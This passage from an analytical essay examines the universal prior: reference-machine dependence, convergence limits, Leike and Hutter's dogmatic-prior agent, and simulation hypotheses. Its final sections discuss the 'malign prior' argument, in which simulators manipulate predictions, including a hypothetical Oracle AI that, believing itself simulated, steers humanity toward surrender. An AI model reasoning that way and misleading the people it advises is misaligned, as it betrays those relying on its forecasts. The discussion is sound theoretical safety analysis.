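UDASSA makes the locator part of its basic definition. An experience gets weight from every program that prints it, and on an ordinary machine, programs that go through a dovetailer contribute only a tiny part of that weight. UDASSA also gives well-defined probabilities in infinite universes, because observers who take more bits to find get less weight and the total stays finite. This weighting may also help with Boltzmann brains, which random fluctuations might assemble in a very old universe, complete with false memories. They could vastly outnumber ordinary brains, but finding one in the surrounding noise might take a very long locator. In *Law without law* (2017), Müller claims that his related theory solves this puzzle.

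The drawback is that some people count for more than others just because they are easier to locate. *UDASSA*, a page of notes by Issa Rice, gives the example of two people on Earth, one of whom is nearer to the natural starting point for coordinates. If that person's address is k bits shorter, their experiences have 2^k times the weight, though neither person feels more real. A person's weight might even change as they move, for example while walking around a park.

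The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this hard to accept. He imagines many identical people in numbered rooms and supposes that the shortest locator gives the room number in binary. On his example machine, each extra digit divides a person's probability by three, so the person in room 1 is 27 times as probable as the person in room 10, whose binary number has four digits. If you wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, the probability of room 1 under UDASSA is 75 per cent. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 then has an expected value of $5, so you should accept it. But you will accept it both times and lose $40 in total. Carlsmith doesn't believe that he would find himself in room 1 three times out of four.

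This is a strong objection to the room-number locator, but nobody knows whether the shortest locator would use room numbers. Carlsmith sees this as a further problem. We would have to compare all possible ways of extracting an experience from a world, and people tend to consider only the few that come to mind. One plausible locator picks a random point in space and time, another picks a random observer, and they lead to different answers to standard puzzles. Carlsmith also doubts that the shortest program must divide neatly into a world and a locator, since some of its bits might serve both purposes. He is open to the universal prior as a general method, but thinks that applying it to questions about who we are is guesswork.

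His doubts weaken UDASSA more than they weaken the case against the dovetailer, because the argument that the dovetailer can't win as a predictor doesn't require us to know the shortest locator or to assume that programs divide into parts.

Finney (2005) raises a different worry in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. He credits Dai with the point that the universal prior gives a halting oracle zero probability, and concludes that we shouldn't build a theory of the multiverse on that prior unless we are certain that no such device can exist.

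### Counting the universe without the locator

Dai can still say that the locator matters for predictions but not for what exists. For the dovetailer's shortness to count in its favor, he needs a reason to leave the locator out when comparing hypotheses about existence.

He might argue that the dovetailer makes it certain that someone observes our data, but ALPHABET does too, presumably with a shorter program. If that certainty were enough to support a hypothesis, no observation could count against either one, and we would prefer the shorter one before observing anything. If we instead measure the share of the dovetailer's output that contains our data, weighting programs by length, we get M_U(x), and the locator's length counts again as a low probability.

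The comparison with distant galaxies doesn't help much either. A theory in which galaxies vanish once they pass beyond our telescopes needs an extra rule that mentions where we are. The theory that keeps the galaxies is therefore shorter even when we include the description of the observer's location, while the dovetailer is shorter only when we leave that description out.

A more promising reason is that our address may not need the same kind of explanation as the laws of nature. Hutter points out that Sun-centered astronomy left people unable to explain why they live on this planet and not another, and hardly anyone regards this as a defect. Dai asks why conditions allow intelligent life, which seems to need an answer in a way that the question about our planet doesn't. But if everything exists, Dai's question becomes like the one about our planet, because observers will find themselves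 only in places where observers can exist.

Under the universal prior, the machine reads one string of coin flips, and each bit halves a program's probability whether it specifies a law or an address. Someone who wants to discount the address therefore needs a principle that doesn't come from program length. That principle would also have to discount the dovetailer's locator without discounting ALPHABET's, since otherwise the list of all strings would be favored and we would lose our explanation of why the world is orderly.

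## Whether evidence corrects the choice of machine

So far, every comparison between the dovetailer and a single universe has depended on the reference machine. Defenders of the universal prior often answer that a poor choice of machine does no lasting harm, because people who start with different machines will agree once they have seen enough data. According to *Realism about the external world*, researchers in algorithmic information theory treat the choice as largely insignificant because any two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor.

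### The limit on errors

Suppose the data come from an endless sequence x, and the shortest program that makes U print x has K_U(x) bits. At each step, the universal prior gives some probability to the bit that actually comes next, and we can count whatever is missing from 1 as its error. Over the whole endless sequence, the errors add up to at most K_U(x) times ln 2, which is about 0.693:

Σ (1 − M_U(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})) ≤ K_U(x) · ln 2.

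The proof has three steps:

1. The shortest program for x contributes at least 2^(−K_U(x)) to the prior of every beginning of x, so no beginning ever has a lower probability than that.
2. The probability of a beginning is the product of the probabilities that the prior gave to its bits, one after another. This product therefore never falls below 2^(−K_U(x)).
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the values of −ln p for the successive bits add up to at most K_U(x) · ln 2. Since 1 − p is never greater than −ln p, the errors add up to at most the same amount.

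If another machine V needs a 300-bit translation string to imitate U, then K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + 300. The limit for V is therefore at most 300 · ln 2, or about 208, higher than the limit for U, however long the sequence is.

| K_U(x) in bits | Limit on total error, using U | Limit using V | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 277 | 300% |
| 1,500 | 1,040 | 1,248 | 20% |
| 16,000 | 11,090 | 11,298 | 2% |

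We can also count wrong guesses. Leike notes that someone who predicts a deterministic sequence with the universal prior makes at most K_U(x) errors. Each time the more probable bit is wrong, the product falls by at least half, which can happen at most K_U(x) times. By this measure, changing the machine adds at most 300 errors, very few for anyone who observes millions of bits.

But the errors can come at any time. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, which allows rare large errors late in the sequence. They also show that after n ones in a row, the probability of a zero is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. The universal prior therefore gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is a simpler number. Rathmanner and Hutter reply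 that both probabilities are tiny, and that we seldom know exactly how many observations we have made. However, which numbers are simple depends on the machine, and on a suitable machine 982,093 is simpler than a million.

### What converges

Most sources of data involve some chance. Let μ be a computable rule that gives the true probability of each next bit, and let K_U(μ) be the length of its shortest description. The universal prior never gives a string less than 2^(−K_U(μ)) times its true probability, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states for semicomputable hypotheses in general. An argument like the one above then limits the expected total of the squared differences between the two predictions:

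Σ E[(M_U(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) − μ(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}))²] ≤ K_U(μ) · ln 2 + a constant.

E is the average over everything the source might produce, weighted by the true probabilities. A change of machine that adds 300 bits to the description of μ again raises the main term by about 208.

This limit implies that predictions of the next bit converge to those of μ with probability 1, as Solomonoff proved. Predictions about the whole future converge too, in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities M_U and μ assign to any event, however far ahead, shrinks to zero. The predictions of two people who use U and V both approach those of μ, so they also approach each other.

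"With probability 1" allows exceptions. *Solomonoff induction* points out that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although a computable source produces such sequences with probability 0. The probabilities that the priors give to the data as a whole don't need to converge either. U could keep giving the data 2^300 times the probability that V does, however long the sequence grows. Only the average factor per bit must approach 1, and here it is about 1.07 after 3,000 bits and 1.0007 after 300,000.

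The source doesn't have to be computable. Laplace's simple rule, which is Carnap's rule with λ = 2, learns a coin's bias even if that bias is uncomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the universal prior's loss exceeds that of any computable rule of this kind by at most the rule's complexity times ln 2, plus a constant.

As Sterkenburg argued, these results don't depend on a preference for short programs. They need only dominance, which means that for each semicomputable hypothesis, the prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the universal priors are exactly the weighted averages of semicomputable hypotheses. They also considered a looser definition that includes every semicomputable prior with dominance, which gives a strictly larger class.

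Wood and his co-authors illustrate the difference by taking a dominant prior, setting the probability of each possible first bit to exactly one half, and halving the probability of every longer string. The result still dominates every semicomputable hypothesis, but no universal machine produces it. On every universal machine, some programs stop, so M_U(x0) and M_U(x1) add up to less than M_U(x), whereas this prior's probabilities for the first bit add up to exactly 1. It converges as well as the other priors do, which is another reason not to infer a real universal machine from successful prediction.

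Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such averages belong to the same class of priors as before, so choosing the weights again amounts to choosing a machine.

### Short data and background knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter's first reply to people who worry about the choice of machine is that, because of convergence, the choice matters only for short sequences. Their second is to put what we already know in front of the new data. If y records our background knowledge and x is a short new sequence, we predict the continuation of yx, which is long even when x has only ten bits. In the extreme case, y would contain all scientific knowledge.

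The advice works well in ordinary cases. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits. Before the first image, the limit on total error is about 693,000. After one image, a predictor needs only the instruction to copy it, so the limit on future error falls to a small constant. Background knowledge lowers the limit in the same way, because the predictor makes some of its errors on that knowledge before the new data arrive.

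But the knowledge has to reach the machine as a string of bits, and someone has to choose the code. If a short program converts one code into another as the data arrive, then switching codes has the same effect on predictions as switching to a nearby universal machine. A long record doesn't always remove the effect. Choose a number n and build a machine F as follows:

- If the input begins with 1, F runs the rest on U but reverses every output bit after the nth.
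- If the input begins with twenty zeros, F runs the rest on U and changes nothing.
- On any other input, F prints nothing.

F is universal, and for the first n bits it makes exactly the same predictions as U, whatever the data are. At the next bit, it predicts almost the opposite. If U assigns 99 per cent probability to a 0, F assigns about 99 per cent to a 1. We get nearly the same result by keeping U and swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 in our records after the nth bit, which is a version of "grue".

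Let n be the length of our background knowledge, say 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. F can imitate U with 20 extra bits. To imitate F, U needs at most 64 bits for the number n, plus a short routine that reverses bits. So F is close to U and makes the same predictions throughout the record, but a different one for the next observation. The record therefore can't count against F. This supports Neth's point that long-run agreement doesn't solve Goodman's riddle.

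Defenders can answer that F soon recovers, and that its total log score can never be more than 20 bits worse than U's. F is also contrived, because its designer had to know where our record would end, and someone who picked a simple machine before seeing the data would be very unlikely to pick this one. That seems right, but it excludes F by appealing to naturalness again. Background knowledge protects us from a machine that is slightly odd by accident, but we can't use it to determine which machines are odd.

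The order in which we record evidence also affects the predictions. Suppose we have eight observations, four zeros and four ones. If we write them as 01010101, an ordinary machine will tend to give 0 the higher probability of coming next, but if we sort them into 00001111, it will tend to favor 1. Dates settle the order of a series of measurements, but much scientific knowledge has no natural order. There are about 2^8529 ways to arrange a thousand facts, so a person who chose the order could hide a message of more than 8,000 bits in it. That is enough to describe a favorite hypothesis, which would then need fewer bits of its own.

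Rathmanner and Hutter also mention supplying y to the machine as a separate input and measuring the complexity of each hypothesis given y. They recommend this when the knowledge is a partial theory rather than a list of observations. They regard the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory, and a code and an order are still needed.

### Approximations that need not agree

All of this assumes that we can calculate the universal prior, which no program can do. Defenders usually reply that we can approximate it. Neth argues that they can't combine this reply with the appeal to convergence:

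1. Exact universal priors converge because each one dominates the others. If one of them gives an event a positive probability, so do all the rest.
2. No exact universal prior is computable, so a person or an AI system that wants to use one needs a computable approximation p. It should be a proper probability distribution, since otherwise it would recommend sets of bets that are certain to lose money.
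3. Every computable distribution p gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by building a sequence D against p. Start with 0, then at each step calculate what p expects and write down the other bit. If p is undecided, write 0. D is computable because p is, and p never gives the next bit of D more than an even chance, so the probability of the whole sequence is zero.
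4. A different approximation p′ has its own sequence D′, and p′ may give a positive probability to D. The two approximations then disagree about which events are possible, and the theorem about convergence no longer applies.
5. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that when p allows for something that p′ rules out, p gives a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence.

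A simple pair of distributions shows how this can happen. Let p′ treat the data as tosses of a fair coin. Putnam's method then builds the sequence of all zeros against p′. Let p give half its weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After ten zeros, p assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to the zeros continuing forever, and this rises towards 100 per cent with more zeros, while p′ still assigns it a probability of zero. Both distributions are far cruder than any serious approximation to the universal prior, but every computable approximation similarly fails to learn some computable sequence.

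So, according to Neth, we can't have priors that we can use and that also agree in the long run. If we use approximations, the difference between a natural machine and a gruesome one may never disappear. Even two approximations to the same prior may disagree forever.

Neth discusses the objection that an approximation is only a calculating tool. On this view, my real probabilities are those of the exact prior, and I use a program to estimate them, as I might use a calculator to estimate a square root. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior. But a physical reasoner can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it isn't clear what would make the exact prior mine.

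Rathmanner and Hutter compare the universal prior to perfect play in chess, which would require a search through every possible game. Nobody can carry out that search, but programs that examine a small part of those games play extremely well. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can tell when a chess program has finished analyzing a position, but we can't tell how close an estimate of the universal prior's next prediction is, and further calculation may make the estimate worse. *Solomonoff induction* adds that we have to stop calculating at some point to make a prediction. If we use a computable rule to decide when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

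The best reply is probably to assume that our data come from a source that needs much less computing time than our predictors do. This excludes the sequence that defeats p, because its source would have to run p at every step and do the opposite. If we require every approximation to include all the sources that the assumption allows, the approximations converge on the truth, and therefore on each other. Neth considers requirements of this sort and objects that they rule out some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. This objection is serious for someone who wants a prior with no assumptions except computability, but less so for someone who only wants scientists with different machines to agree. But, as we saw, a limit on computing time might exclude our own universe.

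### Reasoners who choose what to observe

The theorems on prediction also assume that the data do not depend on what the predictor does. But scientists choose their experiments, and a bad prior can lead them to avoid the experiment that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies this problem for the idealized agent AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight.

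Under their indifference prior, the agent expects the same rewards from every plan. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of its program, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. It then runs the rest of the program on U with the resulting actions. Since coin flips set the first m bits, these actions are random whatever the agent chooses.

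This machine needs m extra bits to imitate U, because it has to read m zeros to leave the actions unchanged. For an agent that plans a million steps ahead, m is a million, so any reasonable limit on the length of translation strings would exclude the machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine unnatural and note that the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

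Their dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. It can be built for any computable policy, meaning a rule that sets the agent's action after each possible history. The construction uses a world that behaves as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 1/2 to this world and ε/2 to the ordinary prior, where ε is a small number.

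As long as the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 per cent sure that disobedience brings permanent punishment. Its expected reward from disobeying is then less than 0.01, even if disobeying would earn the maximum reward in an ordinary world. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from obeying, it will obey, and so it never learns that disobedience would go unpunished.

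The machine for this prior needs only about seven extra bits to imitate U when ε is 0.01. To imitate that machine, U needs roughly a description of itself, the policy and ε. If the policy is as simple as "always do nothing", that might be a few hundred bits, which is no more than many ordinary programming languages need to imitate one another.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets only every third bit right, the agent still follows it and does worse than random guessing. This is consistent with the limits on error, because the agent may assign high probability to the correct bit and still output the wrong one, since it expects punishment for departing from the policy. It also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but not those of actions it never takes. An agent that maximizes only the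 next reward avoids the problem, because later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, about one pick in a hundred would come from the ordinary part of the prior, so the agent would sooner or later disobey and discover that nothing happens. Leike and Hutter describe another method, by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the choice of machine. But in a world with real traps, an agent that tests every threat will eventually fall into one. Lattimore's agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to reduce its reward drastically. Evidence can therefore correct a dogmatic prior only if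 the agent takes actions that look too risky under that prior.

If two hypotheses give the same probability to every observation that anyone could make, no experiment can change the odds that the reference machine gave them.

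## What the choice of machine does to simulation hypotheses

If a computer in another world simulates ours exactly, we see what we would see if our world weren't simulated. Our observations are therefore equally probable whether or not we are in such a simulation, so they don't change the prior odds, which depend on the choice of reference machine.

### A reversal of the odds

Suppose that machines U and V can each imitate the other with a 100-bit translation string, and that the shortest programs for the two hypotheses have these lengths.

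| Machine | Unsimulated world | Simulated world | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,000 bits | 1,010 bits | 1,024 to 1 against the simulation |
| V | 1,100 bits | 1,080 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 for it |

The unsimulated world takes 100 more bits on V than on U, and the simulated one takes 70 more. Both changes are consistent with the invariance theorem, but the odds shift by a factor of 2^30, about a billion, and now favor the simulated world. V needn't be a contrived machine, since two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by 30 bits in the relative length of two programs this long.

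Changing the machine can shift the log odds by up to the combined length of the two translation strings. If each string has c bits, the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c). For c = 100, which is small by the standards of real languages, that factor is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A third machine within the same limits could give the unsimulated world 1,100 bits and the simulated one 910, for odds of 2^190 to one in favor of the simulation.

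The convergence results still hold, but they are about predictions. A user of U and a user of V can come to agree on every forecast and still disagree by a factor of a billion about how likely it is that a computer is producing the data.

Evidence does help if the simulation would look different. Suppose the simulation hypothesis gives a 1 per cent chance each day that the builders visibly interfere. Each day without interference then multiplies its weight by 0.99. A user of V, who starts at a million to one in its favor, reaches even odds after about 1,380 such days, and after another 690 is as skeptical as the user of U was at the start. The two users' odds always differ by a factor of a billion, but after enough of these days both are nearly certain that they aren't in a simulation of this kind.

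The choice of machine matters in practice when a simulation has matched our world so far but will depart from it tomorrow. If the lengths in the table include the bits that specify the date, the user of U gives a departure tomorrow a probability of about 0.1 per cent, the user of V gives it more than 99.9999 per cent, and they can't settle the disagreement using the record so far.

### Simulations that somebody built

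A dovetailed universe and a simulation that somebody built are both simulation hypotheses, but program length affects them differently. A dovetailer runs every program, so its locator has to contain the program for our universe, and on an ordinary machine, going through the dovetailer always adds bits. Builders run only the worlds that interest them. If ours is one of those, a short address may be enough to find it, because the laws of the builders' world give rise to the builders, who write the program for our universe.

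Suppose it takes 300 bits to specify the builders' world, 200 to find their computer in it, and 10 to pick out our world from the thousand they run, for a total of 510 bits. If a program that runs our physics directly takes 1,500 bits, producing our data through the simulation takes 990 fewer. So even on an ordinary machine, a program that goes through a simulation in another world can be shorter than the direct program, whereas a dovetailer can't.

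Wei Dai worked out a comparison for built simulations, which Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the world in which someone predicts with the universal prior Predictoria, and the world whose inhabitants might simulate it Adversaria. Dai assumes that both worlds are deterministic and have the same laws, P, though they may start differently. A civilization has colonized Adversaria and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each is something like a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can change crucial events. The two programs then have these lengths:

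Real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

Simulated copy: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | …)

Here K(a | b) is the complexity of a given b, and a pointer is a locator.

The laws cancel exactly because Dai assumes they are the same. They might take 50 bits on one machine and 5,000 on another without affecting the odds. If Adversaria had different laws, the difference in length between the two sets of laws would affect the odds, and that difference depends on the machine.

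The lengths of the starting conditions' descriptions cancel only roughly. Both programs let a civilization develop from the starting state, so neither has to describe one. If both universes begin in similarly smooth states, their descriptions should be about the same length on an ordinary machine. But the states differ, and a machine may allow a shorter description of one than of the other.

The pointers are harder to compare. Both need a routine that turns physical events into the bits recorded by a sensor. A full-scale reconstruction contains a replica of the sensor, so the same routine works for both and its length cancels. A simulation in software would need a different routine. The rest of the pointer is an address. By Hutter's figures, picking out one planet in a universe like ours takes about 78 bits. If each simulation occupies a planet-sized place in Adversaria, its address also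 takes about 78 bits, so each copy has the same weight as the original. A trillion copies together have a trillion times the weight, which is an advantage of about 40 bits.

That advantage disappears if the pointer describes the simulations instead of giving their positions. Suppose a routine of k bits picks out "the simulations of Predictoria". Choosing one of a trillion takes 40 more bits, so each copy has 2^(−40) of the weight a single simulation would have, and together they have the weight of one. Wyeth says in reply to a reader that a civilization with a trillion simulations of you does not get a trillion times the weight of a civilization with one. Which kind of pointer is shorter may again depend on the machine.

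Dai also needs worlds like Adversaria to have not much less total weight than worlds like Predictoria. This would hold if civilizations at our stage often go on to run such simulations. Many might choose not to, but he expects that the others can each run so many that they more than make up for it.

Wyeth adds a term for the moment when the simulators intervene. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits, and only about a million have descriptions shorter than twenty, so easily described moments become rare as time passes. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation where someone intervenes, but this may take a very long time. Thirty-two bits are enough to number any second of the next century, so specifying the moment adds little more than 32 bits to the hypothesis, and a change of machine could easily offset that.

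### How simulators could gain weight in the prior

According to Paul Christiano, the inhabitants of a simple world might run such simulations to influence people elsewhere who base decisions on the universal prior. Mark Xu (2020) sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Very short programs can run large, lawful worlds, and the universal prior doesn't penalize running time.
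2. In some of these worlds, creatures with goals evolve and gradually gain control of most of what happens.
3. They realize that their world has a short program and so contributes to the prior. They work out which places in their world a short routine would read as output, and take control of them.
4. At those places they produce the data that people in another world are trying to predict. Their program keeps its weight as long as it is right, while programs that make mistakes lose theirs.
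5. When an important decision comes, they change the output so that the option they prefer looks best.

Xu uses a programming analogy to explain why a short program might take such a roundabout route. In a version of Python where every letter of a command had to be typed ten times, the shortest program for most tasks would type out "exec" that way and then hand it the rest of the program in ordinary Python. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety feature of the modified language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our world might run another world whose inhabitants simulate ours.

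Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then misleads needs no extra bits to specify the change of behavior, because the change follows from the goals of creatures who evolved in the program's world. This is a reply to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

He also estimates the length of such a program, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Programmers who compete to write short code have written it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest, which he thinks contains about 4 bytes of real information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output. To be safe, he uses a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is making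 an important decision with a particular version of the universal prior.

The 8 bytes for a pattern that produces intelligence are the weakest part of this estimate. Xu bases them on patterns of 10 or 12 cells that can grow without limit or copy themselves, but growth and copying fall far short of intelligence. The spread among the languages is also large, since the difference between 6 and 96 bytes is 720 bits, or a factor of about 5 × 10^216 in the odds. The Game of Life could therefore be a serious alternative to our own physics on one machine and negligible on another.

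### What the simulators don't know

Xu justifies taking the shortest version by looking at the problem from the simulators' side. He calls the universal prior "a collection of priors", one for each reference machine. The simulators don't know which machine people in another world use. But they can influence only people whose machine gives the simulators' world a short program, so they can ignore everyone else.

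If the simulators divide their effort equally among all the data streams that people might be trying to predict, each stream gets a small share of their program's weight. If they serve only one stream in a million, each stream they serve gets a million times as much. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, so ignoring the other worlds increases the weight of each remaining stream by 20 to 30 bits. Concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that is important adds another 10 bits.

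These 30 to 40 bits are far fewer than the 720 that separate two ways of writing the Game of Life. So whether simulators have much influence over us depends mainly on how many bits our machine needs to describe their world. Their strategy helps only if they are already close to competing with the direct program for our data.

The choice of machine also determines which simulators matter. Xu argues that a program's weight falls so fast with its length that the simplest civilization on a given machine may have most of the influence. The efforts of civilizations that want different things may therefore not cancel out. A change of machine could make a different civilization the simplest and reverse the forecast that the most influential civilization wants us to believe.

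A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay suggested that our physics might put us at a disadvantage. People presumably choose a reference machine that looks simple in their universe. If our universe still needs a long program on that machine while other universes need short ones, simulators could predict this and concentrate on people like us. Deutsch's question about the physics behind our notion of computation matters in practice here, because a civilization might misjudge its own complexity by using the computers that are easiest for it to build.

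Xu discusses choosing the machine at random as a defense. We could make its design depend on very precise historical data, so that simulators would have to reproduce our history in detail to know which machine we use. This works only if simulating such detail takes a lot of resources in their world and if civilizations that favor different machines can't coordinate. It might protect us from manipulation, but we still wouldn't know how probable a simulation is, because we have no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen machine to give the right odds.

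The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The argument requires that understanding the prior well enough to control it take less computing power than using it. Otherwise the simulators couldn't control it, because they are inside one of the programs that the people they want to influence are running. One reply to the post is that such differences in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That makes the attack possible, but it doesn't show that a world with a short program would contain simulators efficient enough to carry it out.

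### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument altogether. He thought that the universal prior is the right basis for reasoning, so if it gives a simulation hypothesis significant weight, we should too, and there is no attack. He changed his mind in part because the universal prior doesn't account for the predictor's own place in the universe.

Because of this omission, the prior does not favor data from a sensor attached to a thinking being over data from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A direct program for our data therefore needs bits to point to a predictor. Simulators care only about predictors, so their program can leave out most of those bits. The comparison then depends on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to one particular predictor in Predictoria. Wyeth isn't sure, but he doesn't think the pointer can take many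 more bits than the laws. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so its laws should make intelligence easy to describe, and a short description of intelligence makes the predictor easy to point to.

He compares the reasoning to an argument for God. Someone who is surprised to be a conscious being and not a rock might conclude that a conscious creator wanted them to exist, and then worry about what the creator will punish. Most of us don't find this convincing, because we don't think we were randomly assigned to an object in the universe.

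Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there by itself. If a program had to describe intelligence explicitly, the same description could be used to point directly to the predictor in Predictoria. Life may also have to evolve quickly, because specifying a very late time can take many bits. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, though which ones do depends on the machine. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power, and they must care about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to work out what Adversaria wants. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth expects Adversaria to have no great advantage at the start and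 to lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

One reader objected that no observation could ever correct an excessive prior for a simulation, since simulations are indistinguishable from reality. Wyeth answered that we learn something as soon as the simulators break a promise. Belief in a threat can last longer, because someone who always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real. Leike and Hutter's agent with a dogmatic prior is in the same situation. A reference machine on which a threatening simulator has a short program can therefore keep its influence, even though the hypothesis makes testable predictions.

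### Counting observers equally

David Matolcsi (2024) claims that the argument doesn't need the universal prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines that humanity asks an AI, the Oracle, whether to fight an alien civilization or give in to its demands. The Oracle reasons that simulations of an Oracle facing such a decision take few resources to run, so there may be millions of simulated decisions for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose builders want to influence real Oracles. It also thinks human values are less common in the multiverse than the aliens' values, so the builders are more likely to favor the aliens. It therefore predicts that humanity's president will be happier if humanity surrenders, because it expects the simulators to make this prediction come true.

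Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's essay, also thinks the problem extends beyond the universal prior and threatens any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Her version of the argument still needs a measure of simplicity, while Matolcsi's seems to need only a count of simulations.

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which Matolcsi's Oracle has in mind, relies on this kind of counting. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations survive long enough to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of those that survive want to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He thinks that if most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we can't tell from our experience whether we are, our credence that we are simulated should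 equal the fraction of such people who are.

Suppose one civilization in a thousand runs a million simulations, each with as many people as an ordinary history. There are then a thousand simulated histories for every real one. The table compares weighting all histories equally with applying the odds from our example to each simulated history separately.

| Method | Weight of a simulated history relative to a real one | Credence that we are simulated |
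|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 99.9 per cent |
| Program length on U | 1/1,024 | 49 per cent |
| Program length on V | 1,048,576 | 99.9999999 per cent |

Equal counting doesn't use a reference machine, but it works only within a world whose contents we already know. We don't know whether one civilization in a thousand runs simulations, or one in a billion, or none. We need a prior to average over these possibilities, and if we choose a universal prior, the result again depends on the reference machine. Also, if somebody had simulated us under laws different from their own, our evidence about what computers can do would be about the wrong world.

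We also have to decide whether to count moments or whole lives. Matolcsi supposes that simulators spend similar amounts of computing on whole Earths and on short simulations of single people at interesting moments. Since he thinks they would be especially interested in how people reason about simulations, he considers it likely that he is in a short simulation while he writes about the subject. When he is at the beach, he puts the probability below 50 per cent. Someone who counts whole lives would give the same probability in both situations.

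Matolcsi concedes that in an infinite universe the counts are undefined, because neither group has a definite share of an infinite total. The usual remedy he mentions is to weight universes, and moments within them, by the length of their descriptions. He finds this intuitive for universes but "very wacky" for moments. A friend who accepts the theory told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls, because it made us easier to point to. Matolcsi has no better measure to offer, and using this one makes his argument the same as Christiano's. His version therefore avoids the choice of machine only if the universe is finite and we already know roughly what it contains.

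### What could settle the odds

Visible interference by simulators would be strong evidence for a simulation, and a long period without interference counts against simulators who interfere often. Neither affects the odds of a simulation that nobody ever disturbs. Setting those odds would require an argument that one reference machine is the right one. Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that "no answer is in sight", and the later proposals don't seem to have produced one.

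Failing that, we could write both programs in many languages and see whether the same one is always shorter. The limit of 2^(2c) is a worst case, and parts that the programs share, such as the laws in Dai's comparison, cancel in every language. If the programs for simulated worlds were longer by similar amounts in every language people have designed, that would be a reason to expect we aren't simulated, but only for someone who trusts those languages. But nobody can write the program for Adversaria without knowing which simple worlds produce simulators.

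We could also accept a range of machines and hold a range of credences, as some philosophers recommend when evidence doesn't justify a single number. If we accept only U and V, our credence that we are simulated ranges from about 0.1 per cent to more than 99.9999 per cent. Evidence normally narrows such a range, but it will never narrow this one.

A wide range of probabilities can still be enough to decide what to do. Matolcsi says he would refuse a $100 bet on soon seeing a farewell message from the simulators in the sky, although he gives this a decent probability, because the money would be worthless if they were about to switch him off. He acts mostly as if he weren't simulated, since his choices matter far more if he isn't. Suppose a decision matters 10^12 times as much in an unsimulated world. Even a user of V, whose odds are a million to one in favor of the simulation, should then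 give the unsimulated case about a million times more weight, so users of U and V will do the same thing. A user of the third machine, on which the odds are 2^190 to one for the simulation, will act differently.

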